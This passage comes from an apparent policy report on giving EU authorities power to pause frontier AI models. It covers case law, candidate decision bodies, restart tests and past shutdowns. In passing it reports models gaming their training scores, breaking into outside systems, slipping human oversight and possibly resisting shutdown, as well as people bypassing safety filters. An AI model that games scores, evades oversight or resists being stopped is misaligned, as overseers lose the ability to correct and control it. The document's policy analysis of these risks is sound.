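The share of harm a pause would prevent is the easiest number to forget. If a rival would release a similar model two months later, a European pause might prevent only a tenth of the harm, and the harm would have to be about 34 times the cost of the delay to justify the pause. The share also falls if researchers keep making progress during the pause and release everything when it ends. Larsen and colleagues call this build-up an overhang and note that almost every method of slowing AI creates one. They still think a delay can be worthwhile, since it gives researchers more time for safety work and officials may be able to lift the limit gradually.

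Officials should not adopt this formula's result automatically. The starting figure of 5 per cent is an expert judgement, and someone who starts at 1 per cent gets only a 7.5 per cent chance of danger after the same failed test. The size of the harm is a separate problem, because if human extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, even a tiny chance of it justifies any pause, though EU law has a way to exclude that conclusion.

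### What the precautionary principle allows

The Commission explained how it understood the precautionary principle in a communication of February 2000. It said officials should first identify a possible harm and evaluate the scientific evidence as fully as they can. If the evidence gives reasonable grounds for concern but leaves the risk uncertain, they may either act or decide that the risk is acceptable.

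The communication then requires any measure to be proportionate to the level of protection that the authority wants, treat similar cases alike and be consistent with earlier measures. Officials must examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and must review the measure as the science develops. They may not use precaution to justify arbitrary decisions.

The EU courts turned similar ideas into law in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, case T-13/99. Farmers added virginiamycin, an antibiotic made only by Pfizer, to animal feed to promote growth. In 1998 the Council withdrew the drug's authorisation because it was concerned that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's own scientific committee had concluded that there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern.

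In 2002 the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It held that an authority cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk but need not wait for conclusive proof. The risk must be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available" when the authority acts. The authority may depart from its scientific advisers' opinion, provided it gives reasons of a comparable scientific standard.

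A compute figure alone would be hard to justify as a trigger under the *Pfizer* standard, because it measures how much computation went into an AI model and not any specific danger. A failed test for cyberattack ability, or an incident like the one at AISI, is much closer to the evidence the court accepted. A general fear that some future model might escape human control is closer to the hypothetical risk the court ruled out, though evidence from incidents could change that. The court did not set a minimum probability, so a 30 per cent chance of danger is not automatically too low.

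*Pfizer* is a weaker precedent for weighing the harms of a pause. Farmers could raise animals without virginiamycin, and the court could put public health ahead of a company's sales. But a frontier model may itself protect health and safety. In 2026, defenders were using AI to find and repair software flaws, and pausing a better model could leave hospitals exposed to attackers who already had a similar one.

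The objection is that precaution also counts against delay, because a patient who dies while a useful medical tool is on hold has suffered an irreversible harm too. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a general version of this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because every option carries risks, including regulation.

The objection succeeds against a rule that AI must stop until someone proves it safe. It is less effective against the EU's version, which requires officials to weigh the downsides of acting. In the calculation above, lost medical benefits and unrepaired software count as losses from delay. They raise the amount of harm needed to justify a pause, sometimes enough to rule it out. They are also a reason to choose a narrow order over a broad one. If the danger comes from public access to a hacking tool, the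 authority can often let defenders keep it.

The objection also assumes that officials can estimate the benefits and the dangers equally well. Companies usually know more about both, and have more reason to publicise the benefits. The Commission's communication describes a partial remedy. For products such as medicines and pesticides, legislators already require the producer to show safety before sale, and authorities may place the same burden on a producer in other cases, though not as a general rule. A pause clause could place that burden on an AI company after a failed test or a serious incident. Officials would first have to justify their concern with evidence, and the company would then have to supply the missing information. Without that second step, a company could prolong the uncertainty by withholding information, then cite it as an argument against the pause.

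## Choosing who may order a pause

When a failed test or an incident raises serious concern about a model, somebody has to decide whether to pause it. The four plausible candidates are the Commission, acting through its AI Office; the AI Board, where the member states sit; the Scientific Panel, if legislators gave it more power; and a new, independent review board. Whoever decides should be able to act within days, understand the technical evidence, withstand pressure from companies and governments, and answer to voters for the result. The last two requirements conflict, because a body that politicians can dismiss is easier to hold to account but also easier to pressure.

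### What the existing bodies have done so far

The AI Office has more staff for the job than the other bodies, though not many. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen told a Polish MEP that it employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The unit did not grow over the summer. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put it at 36 people in late July, and the New York Times put it at about 40 two months later. The newspaper's reporters, Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang, found from more than 20 interviews that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

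The AI Omnibus obliges the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff, money and equipment, and Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that 38 more people would join the Office to monitor AI companies. But recruitment has been difficult. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the safety unit had no head until December 2025, a year and a half after the Office opened, and that the post of lead scientific adviser was still empty then. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the Office's €46.5 million with the £100 million the UK's AI Security Institute started with, and noted that at least two of the Office's staff had left for the institute in 2025.

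Contractors fill some of the gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for help assessing the risks of general-purpose models. In March, The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including METR, to help it spot signs that models are evading human oversight.

Forty people could probably handle one emergency, though they would have to test the model, write reasons that hold up in court and check that the company obeys, while still supervising every other provider. Two emergencies at once would be much harder. Something close to this happened in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within days of each other that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

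The Office's work on those break-ins gives some idea of its pace. It found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient and sent them formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, although formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The powers had taken effect four months earlier. That pace is normal for a case that may end in a fine, but far too slow for an emergency. Axel Voss, a German MEP from von der Leyen's own party, has complained that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-changing technology.

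The official dealing with Mythos in May could not have asked the Scientific Panel for help, because the panel had no members yet. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of all 60 members on 1 June. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. On 9 October they held a special meeting on models escaping control, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself.

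By the time the scientific panel first met in person, on 23 November, it had already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes members still settling the scope of their first work on cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, and mentions no qualified alert. Most of the experts have academic jobs, so they cannot be on call all year unless their terms change.

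The AI Board is slower still. Uuk reports that it held its tenth meeting on 18 November and expects to hold the next in early March. Members heard about recent technical developments but also discussed AI literacy and road tests for driverless vehicles. From March, the board's elected chairs will serve two-year terms, which should give it more continuity than the six-month rotation of the Council presidency.

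### Scrap metal, short selling and the limits on EU agencies

EU law limits how much power a body outside the main institutions can hold. The rule comes from a dispute in which Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested its bill under a scrap metal scheme. In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, charged steelmakers for the scrap they used and used the money to subsidise imported scrap. Its executive, the High Authority, left the running of the scheme to two bodies under Belgian private law.

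In 1958, the Court of Justice annulled the High Authority's decision against Meroni in *Meroni v High Authority* (case 9/56). The Court held that an executive could delegate clearly defined powers if a court could check their use against objective criteria. The executive could not delegate discretion so wide that it amounted to making economic policy, because that would transfer responsibility to people who did not hold it under the treaties.

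A strict reading of *Meroni* would rule out almost any review board with binding powers, but the Court relaxed the doctrine in January 2014, in case C-270/12. The case concerned a power that legislators had given the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's agency for financial markets, after the financial crisis. ESMA could ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less) in an emergency. The United Kingdom, then a member state, argued that the agency had far too much discretion.

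The Court disagreed. ESMA could act only if a threat to the orderly functioning of markets or to financial stability crossed borders and national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the financial system, and its measures expired after three months unless it renewed them. The Court also noted that the work required technical expertise. Unlike the scrap bodies, ESMA was created by the EU's legislators, and people could challenge its acts in the EU courts. An agency may therefore give binding orders that involve some judgement if the law sets precise conditions for them.

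A court is likely to leave an AI board less power if the trigger for a pause is vague. A board that could halt any model posing "an unacceptable risk to the public", the phrase in Amodei's American proposal, would have to decide how much danger Europeans should accept in return for the benefits. That looks like the policy-making that *Meroni* forbids. A board's power would be easier to defend in court if it were limited to suspending the release of models that had broken into a defended network in a test, where the company's safeguards did not prevent the same behaviour in ordinary use.

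The treaties themselves make the Commission responsible for carrying out EU law, so legislators can leave it harder choices, though they must still settle the essential points in the legislation. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it needs no separate delegation.

Banking law divides the decision between an agency and the Commission. When a large bank is failing, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, draws up a plan for dealing with it. The plan takes effect only if the Commission, which has 24 hours to decide, endorses it. The Council can also block it in some circumstances. On 7 June 2017 the agency adopted its plan for Spain's Banco Popular, and the Commission approved it the same morning. In 2024 the Court of Justice held, citing *Meroni*, that the Commission's approval had made the plan binding, so investors who wanted to challenge it should have sued the Commission.

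An AI review board could prepare a complete pause order in the same way and send it to the Commission with a deadline of a day or two. But bank supervisors collect data all year and write plans for a bank's failure in advance, so a board that first saw a model on the day of the emergency could not work as fast as they do.

### ESMA's ban on binary options

ESMA has used a similar power against binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on whether a price will rise or fall, often within minutes. Most of the retail investors who bought them lost money. From January 2018 ESMA could ban the sale of a financial product across the EU for three months at a time. It asked the public for evidence on binary options that month, announced a ban on selling them to retail investors in March, and brought it into force on 2 July. It renewed the ban three times and let it lapse after a year, when most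 national regulators had permanent measures of their own.

The law required ESMA to show that the product raised a significant concern about investor protection or threatened the markets, that existing EU rules did not address the problem, and that national regulators had not done enough. ESMA also had to weigh the benefits of acting against the harm that acting could do to investors and the market. It did not have to show that the sellers had broken a rule. Drafters of a pause clause could adopt these conditions almost unchanged, because the conditions fit the case the AI Act handles worst: a model that complies with every rule and is still dangerous.

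The ban also gave slower authorities time to catch up. ESMA did not have to decide permanently whether anyone should sell binary options, and it never banned them for professional investors.

But six months from the first request for evidence to the ban would be a long time in AI. ESMA can move faster. In March 2020, when markets collapsed at the start of the pandemic, it used its emergency powers to lower the threshold at which investors had to report short positions. But that order only required information, so a mistake would have done little harm. ESMA's evidence for the ban was also simpler than an AI regulator's would be, because it could count how many customers had lost money. A regulator considering a new model would often have to act on a test result, before anyone had suffered harm.

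### The crisis power over online platforms

Article 36 of the Digital Services Act gives the Commission itself an emergency power. The Commission's 2020 proposal provided only for voluntary crisis protocols. Negotiators added the power in spring 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and reached a deal on the whole law on 23 April.

European Digital Rights and other civil society groups objected in a public statement shortly before the deal. They feared that the Commission could declare an EU-wide emergency by itself and then influence what people could say and read online. They believed an executive should not make such decisions alone, especially under a power introduced too late for public debate.

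The negotiators kept the power but wrote limits into it:

- A crisis means extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it.
- The Commission needs a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, which consists of national regulators.
- The required action must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and may last three months at most. An extension, of up to three more months, needs another recommendation.
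- The platform chooses the specific measures.
- The Commission must publish its decision and report to Parliament and the Council.

Most of these limits would suit a pause clause, but the platform's right to choose its own measures would not, at least in a serious case. A platform can limit the spread of a dangerous rumour in many ways, and officials have good reason not to dictate which. But if a model is helping criminals to attack hospitals and its maker prefers a new warning label to a suspension, the authority needs to be able to order the suspension.

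The required recommendation is the most useful of the limits because it stops the Commission from declaring an emergency on its own. But if the AI Board kept to its present calendar, the Commission could wait months for a recommendation. A pause clause would therefore need to set a deadline for the recommendation, or let the Commission act first and seek approval within days. The Commission is not known to have used Article 36, so nobody can say how quickly the platform regulators would respond.

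### Comparing the four designs

The Commission could act fastest. It also answers to elected politicians, since Parliament can question commissioners and dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority. Its weakness is a lack of independence. The New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, given the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow. Weighing these is part of a political executive's job, but it could also lead the Commission to ignore good evidence because a trade negotiation was going badly. The AI Office also has a divided role, since according to the Commission it both promotes AI innovation and enforces the rules.

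Governments might not accept a pause run by the Commission alone. Agence Europe reported that during the Omnibus negotiations the member states drafted a compromise that would have limited the AI Office's centralised powers.

Giving the decision to the AI Board would meet that concern, and national regulators already take binding decisions together elsewhere. The European Data Protection Board, made up of national privacy authorities, can adopt urgent decisions by simple majority. In autumn 2023 it took about a month to respond to Norway's request for a Europe-wide ban on some of Meta's targeted advertising. That is reasonably fast for 30 or so authorities, but they had years of practice and a law they all knew well. AI Board members would also face pressure at home. France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to spare their own companies, and a vote on pausing a French or German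 model would be far more politically sensitive.

The Scientific Panel has the best expertise, but at present it can only warn and advise. Letting it give orders would take more than a one-sentence amendment to the Act, because the panel would need full-time members, its own staff, and precise conditions on its power like those that led the court to uphold ESMA's. Legislators could strengthen the panel more easily by requiring the Commission to answer every qualified alert within a fixed time.

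A new review board could have all of this from the start, with fixed terms that protect its members from dismissal for an unpopular finding. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a permanent AI Safety Board, but it would sit inside the Department of Commerce. A separate European body could take years to set up. The EU's anti-money-laundering authority started work in July 2025, four years after the Commission proposed it. A new board would also have to recruit from the same small group of specialists that the AI Office has struggled to hire.

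| Design | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Democratic accountability | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, through the AI Office | Days, if it is willing | About 40 safety staff, plus contractors | Weak; it also promotes AI and negotiates trade | Strongest; Parliament can dismiss the Commission | Wide |
| AI Board | Weeks or months | Varies by country | Free of the Commission, but exposed to national interests | Indirect, through national governments | Narrow |
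| Strengthened Scientific Panel | Days, if some members are on call | Strongest today | Strong, apart from members' own ties | Weak | Narrow |
| New review board | Days once it is running; years to set up | Strong, if it can recruit | Strong, with fixed terms | Weak, unless it reports to Parliament | Narrow |

Under the best arrangement, the panel would decide whether the evidence met the trigger, with a few members on call to give a provisional answer. The Commission would then have perhaps 48 hours to order a pause or publish its reasons for refusing. The AI Board would vote on any extension, since by then there would be time to consult governments. This requires no new agency, though a full-time review board could take over the panel's role later if the workload justified it.

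This arrangement makes it less clear who is responsible. If a pause goes wrong, the Commission can blame the experts, and the experts can say that they only answered a question. Publishing both the experts' finding and the Commission's decision would at least let Parliament see who made the mistake.

### Who might capture the decision

AI companies have the most money at stake and employ many of the people who understand the technology. They also have good access to EU policymakers. In a letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, critics complained that the AI Omnibus had been debated in "Reality Checks" with a small, mostly industry group before the Advisory Forum existed. The Forum now has two chairs, one for commercial members and one for the rest, but it has no part in enforcement decisions.

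The panel has some protection against this influence. Its members may not work for a model provider or have a contract with one during their term, and they must publish their interests, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Former employees may serve, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Excluding all former employees would deprive the panel of people who know how laboratories operate. It would be better for members to step aside from cases about a former employer and to wait a year or two after their term before joining any provider.

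Industry influence could also lead to an unnecessary pause. A company would gain from a delay if a rival were about to release a better model, so members with ties to a competitor should recuse themselves as well.

Others worry about the opposite bias. Before joining the panel, Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Moës has led The Future Society, one of the groups behind the red lines campaign and November's open letter. An AI company challenging a pause in court would cite these facts as evidence of bias.

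Having a known opinion on AI risk does not mean that someone will misread a test result. A rule against such opinions would also have to exclude experts who have called the dangers exaggerated, which would leave few candidates. The voting rule helps more than excluding people for their opinions, since an alert needs a majority of the panel and no country can have more than three members. Asking the panel a narrow question also helps, because people who disagree about whether all frontier training should stop can still agree on whether a model got into a network. The panel should publish dissenting opinions so that a court can see how contested a finding was. However, a member who has campaigned for or against action on the particular model should not vote.

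### Unelected experts and political choices

Critics would be right to object if experts made the final decision. Whether a model can attack a power grid is largely a technical question. But scientists have no special authority to decide whether to take the model away from security teams that use it to defend power grids, because that depends on who should bear which risk.

Under the divided arrangement, a commissioner whom Parliament can call to account makes the second decision. The *Pfizer* rule on departing from scientific advice would bind the commissioner. If the panel found a serious danger, the commissioner could still refuse to order a pause, but would need strong scientific reasons, and bad timing for European industry would not be enough. The Commission would also need such reasons to order a pause if the panel found no danger.

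Parliament's power to dismiss the Commission is too drastic to correct a single decision. Legislators could add milder controls, such as a hearing with the responsible commissioner within two weeks of an order or a refusal to issue one. Requiring Parliament's approval before the first order would be unwise, since 720 members cannot examine confidential test results over a weekend.

### Depending on what companies disclose

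Any of the four bodies could reach the wrong conclusion if a company told it too little. The November letter to the European Council warned that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on what providers declare about themselves. The EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group took a similar view that month. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* recommends that Europe build up its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it.

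The Commission depends less on the companies than it did during the Mythos talks in May. It can now demand access to models on the market, and Fortune reported that it reserves the right to interview AI company staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who has seen a worrying test result may be a better source than extensive documentation. However, the Commission's legal right to examine unreleased models remains doubtful. A better-informed board cannot make up for that, so the pause clause itself would have to extend the right of access to those models.

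The panel has weaker access to information. A third of its members, 20 in a full panel, can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Letting the Office refuse is a reasonable way to prevent speculative requests in ordinary research. In a pause case, though, it would let the Office decide how much its own critics could find out, so the clause should require the Office to forward the request.

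Hiring outside evaluators only partly solves the problem. METR works for the Commission, but when it studied Anthropic's research, Anthropic decided what METR could see and how much of the evidence it could publish. An evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill for its next study has a reason to soften its criticism in the current one. Evaluators working on a possible pause should therefore get access through a legal demand from the Commission, which the company cannot withdraw if it dislikes the findings.

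## Setting what stops, for how long, and how work restarts

An authority that orders a pause has to say what must stop. It could stop a model's training, bar the company's own staff from using the model, delay its launch, switch it off for customers or block one dangerous function. Some of these orders are easier for companies to carry out than others, and some cause much more damage.

### Five things an order could halt

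A training run is the simplest to stop. Companies save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they can halt a run and later resume from the last copy. No customer depends on the unfinished model, so the loss falls mostly on the company. If it rents 100,000 chips at €2 an hour each, every idle day costs €4.8 million. In practice it would probably use the chips for other experiments, which would make the pause cheaper but less effective.

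Outsiders may not notice that training has stopped. The legal scholar Perez (2026) reports in *The Law of Stop* that Anthropic undid part of Mythos Preview's training in February 2026 after finding that the model was gaming its scoring. The company froze some of its training environments in April and disclosed neither step until August.

An order can also restrict how a company uses a model internally. In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the most serious level of cyber ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments, where development continued. A complete ban on internal use would do more harm because it would also stop the tests engineers need to fix the model.

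Holding back a release disrupts the fewest people, since nobody relies on the model yet. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June at the US government's request, under protest, and released it in July. People lose whatever benefits the model would have brought during the delay.

Once a model is on sale, its provider can switch it off within hours if it runs on servers the provider controls. But an abrupt stop can be dangerous when a hospital or bank has built a service on the model, and AI agents may be halfway through a task. As Perez points out, switching off the model can leave an agent's own program running on another firm's server, with instructions already issued, and does not undo payments or messages already sent. The order should therefore allow time for an orderly shutdown and, where possible, a switch to an older model. A capable system may also resist being stopped, so the means of stopping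 it should not depend on its cooperation.

The narrowest order blocks a single function. Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, launched with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. An authority could order a company to tighten such a filter while the rest of the model stayed available. Similarly, when Tesla recalled two million cars over a driver-assistance feature in 2023, it changed the software remotely and the cars stayed on the road. But filters also block harmless requests, and people find ways around them. If officials cannot tell whether a filter will work, they may have to switch off the whole model while they find out.

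Switching off access fails once people have downloaded a model's weights, because they can run and alter the model without the developer. An authority could order the developer to stop offering downloads and order hosting sites and cloud companies in the EU to remove their copies. That would reduce casual use, but criminals who already had the model would keep it.

Deletion is hard to check even when a single company holds a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete its face-recognition models, and relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so. A pause on a model with open weights has to come before release, because many people can hold copies afterwards.

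### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez tried to measure how often harmful AI systems are stopped, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents under the same written rules. Perez settled disagreements himself or by a procedure he had set in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

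In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, he found no stop. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped the system. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, public agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut off 34. Only 32 were automatic technical cut-offs.

In 340 of the 972 cases where no stop occurred, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. Legal authority was missing in another 506, and technology in the other 126. Missing authority was therefore the more common obstacle overall, which appears to support new legal powers strongly, but among systems that act as agents, the technology was missing in 30 cases and the authority in only five. Those 30 were mostly vehicles and robots and included only six software agents, so they are weak evidence about frontier models. They still suggest that a pause clause should require companies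 to maintain a working means of stopping their systems, as well as letting officials order a stop.

The 80 per cent figure needs caution for several reasons:

- The database contains reported incidents. A stop that quietly prevented harm is less likely to appear in it.
- Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop, so a single crash will often count as "no stop" whatever the company does next.
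- The two language models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which they had agreed, and changed five.
- The rules classified deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. Treating the disputed cases of this kind as technical would reduce the legal share from 80 to 68 per cent.

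The study is therefore weak evidence of how often a pause would have helped, though it better supports the claim that stopping AI usually takes an institution willing and able to act.

Perez also examined 40 legal instruments, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven, including the AI Act. This count makes such requirements look somewhat rarer in law than they are, because 13 of the 40 are US state laws on companion chatbots. Without those, the count is seven of 27, and nine of the 27 are technical standards or corporate frameworks rather than laws.

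The gap on restarting is more striking, because none of the forty settles who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Perez blames the image of a kill switch, arguing that lawmakers who think of stopping as the single act of switching a machine off regulate the shutdown and forget what follows. Aviation regulators treat a stop as a sequence in which they ground the aircraft, investigate, require a repair, check it and only then allow flights again.

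Another reason for the gap in the AI Act is probably that its powers of withdrawal and recall come from product safety law, under which a manufacturer can replace a faulty kettle with a better one. But an AI company will often want to put the same model back on sale with a changed filter, and the Act does not settle who has to approve that.

### Three real stops

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which allows a temporary limit on data processing. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) restates the authority's concerns, including that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information and did not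 check users' ages.

The Garante's president signed the order alone as a matter of urgency, and the full board ratified it on 8 April, as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records. The lawyer Carlo Blengino objected on the Nexa mailing list (2023) that the order did not explain why the matter was too urgent for the board to meet.

The restart went better. On 11 April the authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI adopted a list of measures by the end of the month, according to Garante Privacy's press release *ChatGPT*. The service returned on 28 April. The main changes, described in IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, were a more visible privacy policy and a form for Europeans who did not want OpenAI to train on their data.

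The courts were much slower. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and a Rome court suspended the fine four months later and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court decided the case on jurisdiction alone and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains. Three years after the authority suspended ChatGPT, the court had still not ruled on the complaints that led to the suspension.

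The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, two days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people. In *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0051R1* (2019), a revised version of the order, EASA acknowledged how little it knew, saying only that "it cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events". A parallel order, *Safety Directive 2019-01* (2019), barred foreign airlines from flying the aircraft commercially into, within or out of the EU. EASA issued this order without the usual full consultation because it was urgent.

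EASA's order had no end date, but from the start it let airlines fly the aircraft empty to a repair site. The aircraft returned to service in Europe in January 2021, more than 22 months later, after changes to its flight-control software and new pilot training. The grounding cost Boeing and the airlines billions. Perez stresses that ending the parallel American grounding required proof that the risk was gone, and did not depend on a date or on completing the accident investigation.

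The US government's order against Anthropic on 12 June 2026 followed the weakest procedure of the three. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier, and Amazon researchers had since found a way around its filters. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours that Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said officials then phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes. That evening the government sent a letter using export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

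Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only spoken evidence of one narrow bypass. Officials blamed the company, accusing it in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) of failing to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

Anthropic later tested the technique on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. This is the company's own account, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had seen the Amazon report, also thought the government had overreacted. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz denies that there was any real bypass. He still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down, and that the White House needs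 the power to demand this when it has a good reason.

To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and government researchers tested it. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes this as the end of a standoff that left the two sides in a fragile truce. The new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests, so some of the disruption continued after the models returned.

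| | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Boeing 737 MAX in the EU, 2019 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | GDPR | EU aviation safety law | US export controls |
| Evidence | Suspected breaches of privacy law | Two fatal crashes, causes still unknown | One reported bypass, which officials described only orally |
| Who lost access | Users in Italy | All operators in Europe, except for repair flights | All users worldwide |
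| Length | About four weeks | Over 22 months | 19 days until Fable 5's return |
| Main cost | Loss of the service in one country | Billions for Boeing and the airlines | Disruption for customers, then more false alarms |
| Restart condition | A published list of privacy measures | Repaired software and new training | A new filter and government tests |

### What a sound order contains

A pause order should state its reasons, even when the evidence is incomplete. EASA did this in a few paragraphs. EU law already requires the Commission to give reasons for its decisions. The Commission could put dangerous technical details in a confidential annex for the company and the courts. The reasons should cover the urgency as well as the danger, which would have answered Blengino's complaint.

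The scope of a stop should match the danger. The worry about Fable 5 was that users could get around a filter, but the order restricted people by nationality, which did not fix the filter and was not something the company could do. An order to block the reported technique within two days, with a wider stop if that failed, would have dealt with the alleged problem with far less disruption. Officials would still be right to stop the whole model if they had good evidence that the bypass gave users access to many dangerous abilities and that nobody could close it quickly.

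If a pause order expires on a fixed date, the model may return to the market before anyone has repaired it. If the order lasts until the company passes a restart test, the authority can keep the model off the market by making the test harder or taking months to assess the results. The order should therefore be short, and the authority should be able to renew it only with evidence that the danger remains. The company should be able to end it early by passing the test.

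Anthropic's figure of over 99 per cent applies to one known technique and is little evidence about the next one. Outside evaluators should try variations that the company has not seen, because it may otherwise train its filter just to pass the test. They should also measure how many harmless requests the filter blocks, because a model that refuses nearly everything is safe but useless to a security team.

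The company should get a hearing before the order or, in an emergency, within days afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, provides for a quick review. As Perez describes it, a company could ask the government to reconsider within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, while the order stayed in force. The bill sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for restarting.

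A company ordered to pause can ask the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision and to suspend it until the court rules. Suspension is the more useful remedy because a final judgment may come long after a 30-day pause has ended. The court would have to weigh the company's losses against the danger to the public, which is difficult if it sees only the company's tests or only the Commission's.

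### An illustrative clause

The illustrative text below shows how these parts fit together. No EU institution has proposed it. It divides work between the Scientific Panel, the Commission and the AI Board as suggested earlier.

> *Illustrative clause on the temporary suspension of a general-purpose AI model*
>
> 1. The Commission may order a company to suspend the training, internal use, release or supply of a general-purpose AI model, or one of its functions, if the Scientific Panel finds specific evidence that this activity seriously endangers public health, safety or security. The company need not have infringed this Regulation.
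> 2. The order shall go no further than the danger requires. It shall allow safety testing and an orderly shutdown, and may exempt essential services.
> 3. The order shall state the evidence, the activity that must stop, the deadline for stopping and the tests for restarting.
> 4. The Commission shall hear the company before giving the order or, in an emergency, within five days of giving it.
> 5. The order expires after 30 days. The Commission may renew it for up to 30 days at a time if the Panel confirms that the danger remains and the AI Board agrees. The suspension may not exceed six months in total.
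> 6. The company may apply to restart at any time. Independent evaluators shall run the tests, and the Commission shall decide within ten working days. It may allow a restart in stages.
> 7. Companies shall maintain the means to carry out such an order, and shall preserve the model and its records during a suspension.
> 8. The Commission may impose daily fines on a company that disobeys an order.

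The clause does not mention court review because the EU treaties already provide it. The 30-day period is based on the cases of ChatGPT and Fable 5, which both returned within that time because their providers could satisfy the authorities by changing software and policies around the model. A company that had to retrain the model itself might need much longer.

The six-month limit is harder to defend, although other EU emergency powers over markets and platforms run for three months at a time. If the model were still dangerous when the limit expired, the Commission would have to rely on its ordinary powers, which are weakest against a company that has broken no rule. Legislators could remove the limit, but the Commission could then keep a model off the market for years under a power meant for emergencies. Legislators could instead let Parliament and the Council approve a longer suspension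 of a particular model, which would be slow but leave the decision with elected politicians.

### Temporary powers that outlast the emergency

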